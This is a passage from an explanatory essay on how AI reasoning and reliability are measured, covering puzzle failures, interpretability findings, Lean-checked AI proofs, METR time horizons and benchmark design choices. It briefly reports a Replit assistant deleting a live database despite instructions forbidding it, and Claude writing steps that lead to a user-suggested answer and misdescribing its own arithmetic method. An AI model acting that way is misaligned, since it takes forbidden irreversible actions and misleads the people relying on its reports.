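Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the problem of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still had trouble at about eight disks. It also wrote less for each request on puzzles it couldn't solve, which a shortage of space can't explain. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

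In the river puzzles, by contrast, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in almost 200 crossings when the boat held four people. The solution is repetitive because two pairs can cross each time and one pair can bring the boat back. Gemini did much worse with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a longer solution isn't necessarily harder to find. The researchers tested only one model, ten times on each puzzle.

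*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models failed rearrangement puzzles that a simple search program solves in less than a tenth of a second. It distinguishes predicting the text of an algorithm's steps from executing the algorithm. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), models that choose one step at a time make shortsighted choices early and rarely recover. When the system looked further ahead to compare possible moves, it recovered much more often. Some of the failure therefore comes from the procedure around the model, which developers can change.

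The failure at eight disks still stands after the criticism, and it shows that these models were bad at carrying out a long procedure without tools. It is less clear whether they couldn't reason, since plenty of people who understand the method would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is a fair way to test execution, but a student who fails through careless arithmetic may still understand integration.

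### What happens inside the network

Pattern matching and reasoning can produce the same answer, so some researchers have examined the computation inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is around 92, while a parallel path works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and the model combines the two results to get 95.

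The model combines learned pieces that also work for other numbers, so it isn't just recalling the answer to one memorised sum. Its method differs from the one taught in school.

The researchers also found separate steps in how the model answered a geography question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, its answer wouldn't have changed this way.

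The model's account of its own work was less reliable. When asked how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. On some harder problems where the user suggested an answer, it worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps leading to it. A model's written explanation is therefore weak evidence of whether or how the model reasoned.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied the internal workings of three small, older models as they failed reworded problems. They took 677 problems from GSM8K and either replaced the names or changed how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table shows how often a right answer became wrong. The last column shows how many of 60 such failures they could reverse by copying the network's internal values at a single layer from its run on the original problem into its run on the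 changed one.

| Model | New names | New number format | Failures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the two runs stayed small from layer to layer when the change left the answer the same, but grew when the answer flipped. By the last layer of Mistral-7B, it was almost ten times as large in the failures as in the stable cases. In Llama-3-8B, most failures passed through a few layers where the researchers could interrupt them, but in the other two models they were spread across the network.

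So the same network can ignore an irrelevant change in one problem and amplify it in another, and the three models fail in different ways. This fits poorly with the idea that a single mechanism, pattern matching, produces every answer. The failures were hard to repair, and the best method corrected only 12.2% of them in Llama-3-8B. These models have 7 to 8 billion weights each, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. The rates count only answers that the new wording made worse, not those it corrected.

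### Proofs that nobody had written

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't reason.

On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, finding even slightly better answers to many optimisation problems than a standard approximation method gives is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code", meaning a mathematical construction at the centre of the argument.

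On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quite quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

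*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum in Anthropic's proof as roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)). OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Because both exponents are above 1, either expression eventually exceeds every fixed power nᵏ, which equals exp(k log n). Both papers seem to compress the calculation in some way and then use a diagonal argument, an old technique that also appears in proofs that hallucination is inevitable.

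A model can't have looked up these proofs, because nobody had written them. The solution to a minor Erdős problem may later turn up in a forgotten paper, but that is very unlikely for a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a separate 940-page attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who says it is far from ready.

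Luck isn't a good explanation either. Lean can reject bad attempts, but checking random strings of symbols wouldn't yield a proof in any realistic amount of time, so the model has to produce useful steps far more often than chance would.

Alpöge guided the work, so the Riemann proof is evidence about a person and a model working together. He wrote that he had chosen two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". A sceptic can also point out that the proofs build on known techniques, but so do human proofs. If recombining learned patterns can produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then calling something pattern matching no longer rules out that it is reasoning.

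### What Lean confirms

This argument depends on the proofs being correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof, which runs to about 17 million lines. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independent checking programs accepted it, so a bug in one wouldn't be enough to let a false proof through. The main theorems in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

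Lean code isn't enough without such checks. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them had Lean code. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the same post about 290 theorems with code. For around 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

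OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none had Lean code. Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

### Uneven ability

A model whose proof has been checked and found correct may still be wrong about other things. Developers can train models in mathematics by marking their answers automatically, but they can't do this for most everyday questions.

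The quality can vary even within one document. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant and confusing. Lean checks the logic of a proof but not its explanations or citations. Claude also showed poor judgement when asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and, as Mowshowitz recounts, called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

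Most of the puzzle failures come from 2025 models, so comparing them with the proofs mixes uneven ability with a year of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra allows a fairer comparison. In November 2026 three computer scientists published a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. It is the first algorithm without random choices proved to run in time proportional to the size of the network. They wrote that Astra had generated all the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Yet the same month, Astra made mistakes in almost 8% of the families of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

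The settings differed, and many of the easy questions involved pictures, so the two results don't measure a single skill. They do show that a model that can solve a hard problem may still fail an easier one. The best current models can reason well enough to make new discoveries, but this ability is uneven across tasks, and the gaps don't match what people find difficult. A brittle answer is evidence of a weakness on that kind of question, but the model's performance on other kinds has to be tested separately.

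## Reliability over repeated attempts and long tasks

A model can also answer the same question inconsistently. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven runs out of ten, so it was capable of the right answer but didn't give it reliably. Testers usually measure capability, or what a system can do, by its average success rate. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds on repeated attempts at the same kind of task.

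### At least once or every time

To measure reliability, researchers run each task several times. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Another, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and makes five independent attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2⁵) but a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (0.8⁵).

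Pass@k is the right measure when someone can recognise a success. A mathematician using Lean can let a model try five times and discard the proofs it rejects. An airline whose chatbot handles refunds can't do this, because each customer sees only one attempt. If five customers make the same request, the airline wants all five answers to be right.

Both formulas assume that the tries are independent and that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solves 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, extra tries don't help, and pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%.

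Real models fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on technical tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model solved about a third of them every time, about a third never, and the rest some of the time. The last row of the table assumes a 50% chance of success on the tasks it solved only some of the time.

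| Model's behaviour | Average success | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 66% | 34% |

For GPT-5, the simple formulas would greatly overstate the benefit of trying again and greatly understate how often it succeeds every time.

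METR runs each task only six times, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved are probably ones it would occasionally fail.

### Whether consistency has kept up with accuracy

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines an agent's reliability as the share of tasks it completes in every run. To compare two versions of an agent, the researchers check which tasks only one version completes in every run. The share alone could hide a change, since it would stay the same if the new version gained ten such tasks and lost ten others.

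Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate consistency from accuracy altogether. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers, and they used only the 26 tasks without known errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

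Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

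Some other aspects of reliability improved more. Recent models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The models usually handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

Calibration also improved noticeably. But if a model reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated and users still can't tell from its confidence which results to check. On τ-bench, recent models' confidence scores got better at separating successes from failures, but on GAIA they showed no clear progress and some got worse.

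The consistency formula can make progress look smaller than it is. If a new model solves a task four times out of five and its predecessor always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, though most users would prefer the new model. The settings may also have favoured older models, because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't allow this, so the answers from those models may have varied more. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

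### How errors compound

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer because small error rates compound, as with the move lists for the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

The same assumptions give the number of steps n at which the chance of success falls to s:

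n = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task (s = 0.5), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can manage about 693. The two agents would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the second can do tasks about ten times as long.

People sometimes use this calculation to argue that language models will never manage long tasks. It leaves out several things that happen in practice.

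Agents can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. A coding agent can find many of its errors by running tests. If each line of Lean code in the Riemann proof had had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would have been about one in 24 million.

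Some mistakes cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Sometimes a person fixes the mistake. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

Errors are also correlated. An agent might make no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but misunderstand the tenth and get 10% of its steps wrong. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks, because most of its errors would fall in tasks that had already failed.

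Finally, many steps aren't critical. An agent may open the wrong file, see that it's useless and close it. If only 20 of the 100 steps have to be right, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 82% of the time.

Correlated errors can also make long tasks harder, when one mistake leads to another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. In every turn it receives some of the words and has to add their numbers to a running total.

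Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Written reasoning largely removed this effect, but making the model larger didn't. The effect may help explain why models in the Tower of Hanoi tests made more errors per move on larger puzzles, but it can't be the whole explanation, because those models used written reasoning.

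### Long conversations and several problems at once

Accuracy can fall even in a fairly short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Performance was an average of 39% lower across six kinds of task when the instructions came piece by piece.

Most of this drop was a loss of reliability. The models' best runs were only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad runs grew a great deal. The models often guessed at details the user hadn't given yet, wrote a full answer too early, and then kept it when the missing details arrived. They date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure may not apply to current models. When a conversation has gone wrong, a user can put all the requirements in one message and start again.

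Unrelated material in the same prompt can also make models less accurate. Besides scrambling the text of competition problems, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in a single prompt, told them the problems were unrelated, and graded only the last one. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were less affected. Because of the cost, the researchers tested these three models only on single problems and sets of four, so it is unclear how the models would do on larger sets. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, so some failures may have been due to running out of space.

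To find out why accuracy fell, Golikov and colleagues looked at attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They could do this for three of the open-weight models. While these models worked on the fourth problem, their middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three problems and the reasoning about them. The researchers conclude that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning, and suggest that future models should clear out the old reasoning between steps.

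The attention figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Attending to old text isn't necessarily harmful, and the researchers didn't block that attention to see whether accuracy recovered. For a user with four unrelated questions, the practical answer is to ask them in four separate conversations.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon combines task length and success rate in a single number. METR pays skilled professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human time t, the curve has the form

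P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, the results were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes.

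If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The real figure is lower because success depends on more than a task's length. GPT-5 always failed some two-hour tasks and always solved others. Extending its curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

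A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The measure also assumes a person who is new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less than two hours for one of METR's two-hour tasks.

### From two hours to a working week

Time horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February.

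On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year.

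The individual values are much less certain than the growth. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the older set were long enough to challenge it. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The new set has longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long most of them would take a person.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times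 had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

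METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with clear instructions and a program can mark the results. In one of the new tasks, models had to design a test for METR's own research. Human staff marked the designs and found none good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the charts badly overstate what models can do at work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models.

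METR didn't measure those longer figures. Naam derived them from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete as described. If 15% of office requests are impossible in this way, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a horizon measured on well-specified software tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can be trusted with ordinary office work.

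## How the choice of test decides the verdict

METR's time horizons may differ from Naam's partly because they cover different kinds of work. If so, neither set of figures shows how long AI can work in general.

Psychologists who design tests call this the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If a teacher reads out a spelling test in a noisy hall, the scores partly measure hearing. Similarly, if a logic benchmark requires answers in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong loses the point.

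In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many set out to measure qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical methods to compare models. Without them, readers can't tell a real difference from luck. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a model that scores 83% may be no better.

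Researchers don't agree on the definitions either. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports that experts at a workshop had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for a model, or whether models do it. The workshop also discussed the "jingle fallacy", a psychologists' term for treating two things as the same because they share a name. It is easy to make this mistake with GPT-5's scores of 49% and 91% for the same answers, because both are called hallucination rates.

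At least five choices affect a chatbot's score: the questions, the test setup, the scoring rule, the model version and the people it is compared with.

### Hard questions and embarrassing ones

When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most scores fell although no model had changed.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 10. If the testers remove ten questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 56% and its net score from 30 to 22. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate stays at 75%, because that formula ignores correct answers. Revising a test can therefore make a model look less knowledgeable without changing how cautious it looks.

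Test-makers select for difficulty when they keep the questions that models get wrong. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 factual questions that Google adapted from OpenAI's SimpleQA. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and a later partial filter favoured those that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Such filtering disadvantages the models used as filters, as the revision of AA-Omniscience may have done to models from 2025. In an example more extreme than real filters, two models each know 600 of 1,000 facts, with no connection between which facts they know. If a test-maker keeps only the 400 questions that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 60%, although both know the same number of facts.

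People who post a chatbot's silliest mistakes online look for questions that almost anyone can answer and a model can't, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash.

Both kinds of selection lower a model's score, but one can lead readers to overestimate the model and the other to underestimate it. Readers who expect models to find the same things difficult as humans do may hear that GPT-6 Astra got 98% on very hard mathematics problems and assume that it can do anything easier. When they see a chatbot recommend walking to the car wash, they may assume that it can't do anything harder. To find out how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use, testers have to sample ordinary requests, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations.

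### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach that goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

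| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning. The best run in the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

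In the standard setup, Astra did twice as well with reasoning switched off as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to put its thinking into its visible notes, which this setup keeps.

OpenAI had argued for an adapted setup in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and does the same in ChatGPT, so its setup is closer to what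 customers use.

ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard approach without any company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it added that the standard setup provides all the information needed to solve each game. It also argued that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

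Both arguments are sound, but they support different uses of the scores. The adapter result is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products. The standard result is better for comparing companies, although identical conditions can still favour one of them, just as a typing contest on identical keyboards favours people who learned on that layout. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

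Reports of benchmark scores often omit the test setup. OpenAI's announcement of Astra opened with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming a setup in that sentence. Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did the same. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two models released two months apart.

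The two setups also give different impressions of progress since September. ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with the adapter in November, which is almost no improvement because GPT-6 had already scored close to 100%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model in the standard setup, a gain of nearly eight points.

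Even a perfect score leaves open whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. ARC Prize considers Astra's results a major milestone but does not call the model an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Telling the model to guess

In August 2026 Epoch AI changed how it runs SimpleQA Verified. Each question now comes with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's best guess. Epoch AI chose this wording after trying nine instructions, and the questions with no instruction, on 12 models.

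Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's accuracy could not exceed 18%, however many of the answers it knew. With the instruction, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models that Epoch AI tested again. Epoch retired the old scores because comparing them with new ones would confuse a change of instructions with a change in knowledge.

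The new scores better measure how many facts a model can recall, but they don't show whether it would admit ignorance to an ordinary user, which someone worried about hallucination would most want to know. That choice suits Epoch, which uses the results in a general index of capabilities.

Google scores the same questions differently. If a is the share of all questions that a model gets right, and b is the share of its attempted answers that are right, Google's score is the harmonic mean of the two:

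F₁ = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 50. Its accuracy is 40%, but 80% of its attempted answers are right, so its F₁ score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 53%. A second model answers everything and gets 45 right, so both its accuracy and its F₁ score are 45%. Google uses the F₁ score, which ranks the first model higher. Epoch prefers plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret, and that ranks the second model higher.

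### How testers detect leaked questions

Epoch also suspects that Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the SimpleQA Verified questions. Outsiders can seldom confirm such a suspicion, because only the developer can search the training data. A developer can look for long runs of words that match a test question, but this search misses translations and paraphrases.

Outsiders have to work from the model's answers. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word, which would be very unlikely if it had never seen the text. They can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as with GSM-Symbolic, and see whether the model does much worse on them. A third clue is a score far above what the model's results on similar tests predict, though a model can also be unusually good at one subject.

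Leaks are especially hard to prove in tests of factual knowledge. A model is supposed to learn facts from its training text, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model learned it from an encyclopedia or the answer key. Mistakes in the key are better evidence. SimpleQA's estimated error rate of 3% implies about 130 wrong entries. A model that repeats these mistakes much more often than other models was probably trained on the key, unless it learned the same mistakes from a popular website.

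Comparing scores on public and private questions is a more systematic way to check for memorised answers. On the revised AA-Omniscience, the correlation between models' public and private net scores was 0.991, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lay exactly on a line. A model that had memorised the answers to 50 of 600 public questions it would otherwise have got wrong would have stood out, because its public net score would have risen by about 17 points. Memorising five would have added less than two points, which could pass for chance. The comparison also fails if the private questions leak, which can happen because testers usually have to send them through the company's servers.

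### Which version of the model

A model's name may cover several versions and settings, and a company can choose which of them to report. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five scores had changed after publication. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI said it was considering whether to restore the lower figure.

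Astra's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the run, the setup and the checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved at one stage of training).

Such variation lets companies choose flattering results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. If the score typically varies by two points from run to run, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average. But companies may also have innocent reasons for revising a score. Two of Anthropic's scores in OpenAI's post went up, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that results often change in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies say what they changed.

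### Compared with whom?

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right, because each game can be solved by someone even though the typical person doesn't solve them all, and the score also penalises extra actions.

The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had the same feature. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, one of its organisers said that the average person scored 66%, while the combined answers of five to ten people would contain every correct answer. If five people each had an independent 66% chance of solving a task, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The human score of 100% is therefore like pass@k, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and comparing it with one model's single attempt compares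 a group with an individual.

To set the human baseline for efficiency, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level among the players who finished. Astra, in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

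In other tests, human experts do worse than readers might expect. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared experts' and chatbots' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. Reviewers judged 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect and 5.4% of the chatbots'. One group of experts, who supplied 400 of the 640 human answers, got 21.3% wrong, while the rest got about 11% wrong, so the choice of experts alone could nearly double the human error rate. Reviewers also counted an answer as incorrect if it left out key information, which may penalise busy experts who write briefly.

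### "Wrong most of the time"

In September 2026 the trade publication InvestmentNews reported that chatbots answer financial questions wrongly 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), for which the British company Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, asking each question five times. The 57% is an average over 17 of the models, because Saturn left out one that its maker had retired.

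The scoring rule explains much of the result. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs eight items and a model has an independent 90% chance of including each one, it will pass only 43% of the time, which was also the average pass rate in the study.

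At least 55% of the failures were omissions or other kinds of incompleteness. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures (about 3.5% of all answers) and outdated rules for 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). "Incomplete or wrong" would have been a more accurate headline. But omitting a tax deadline can be expensive, and an invented rule in one answer out of 29 is a serious problem in financial advice.

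Failure rates also varied widely between models and questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, failed 82% of the time, while the best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39%. The average pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules. A person who asks a good model a simple question is therefore much more likely to get a correct answer than the overall average suggests.

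Saturn sells AI tools to financial advisers, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots. This is a reason to look closely at how it chose its questions, though it doesn't make its figures wrong. The consumer organisation Which? instead based its 15 personal finance questions on common searches, which should be closer to what people ask.

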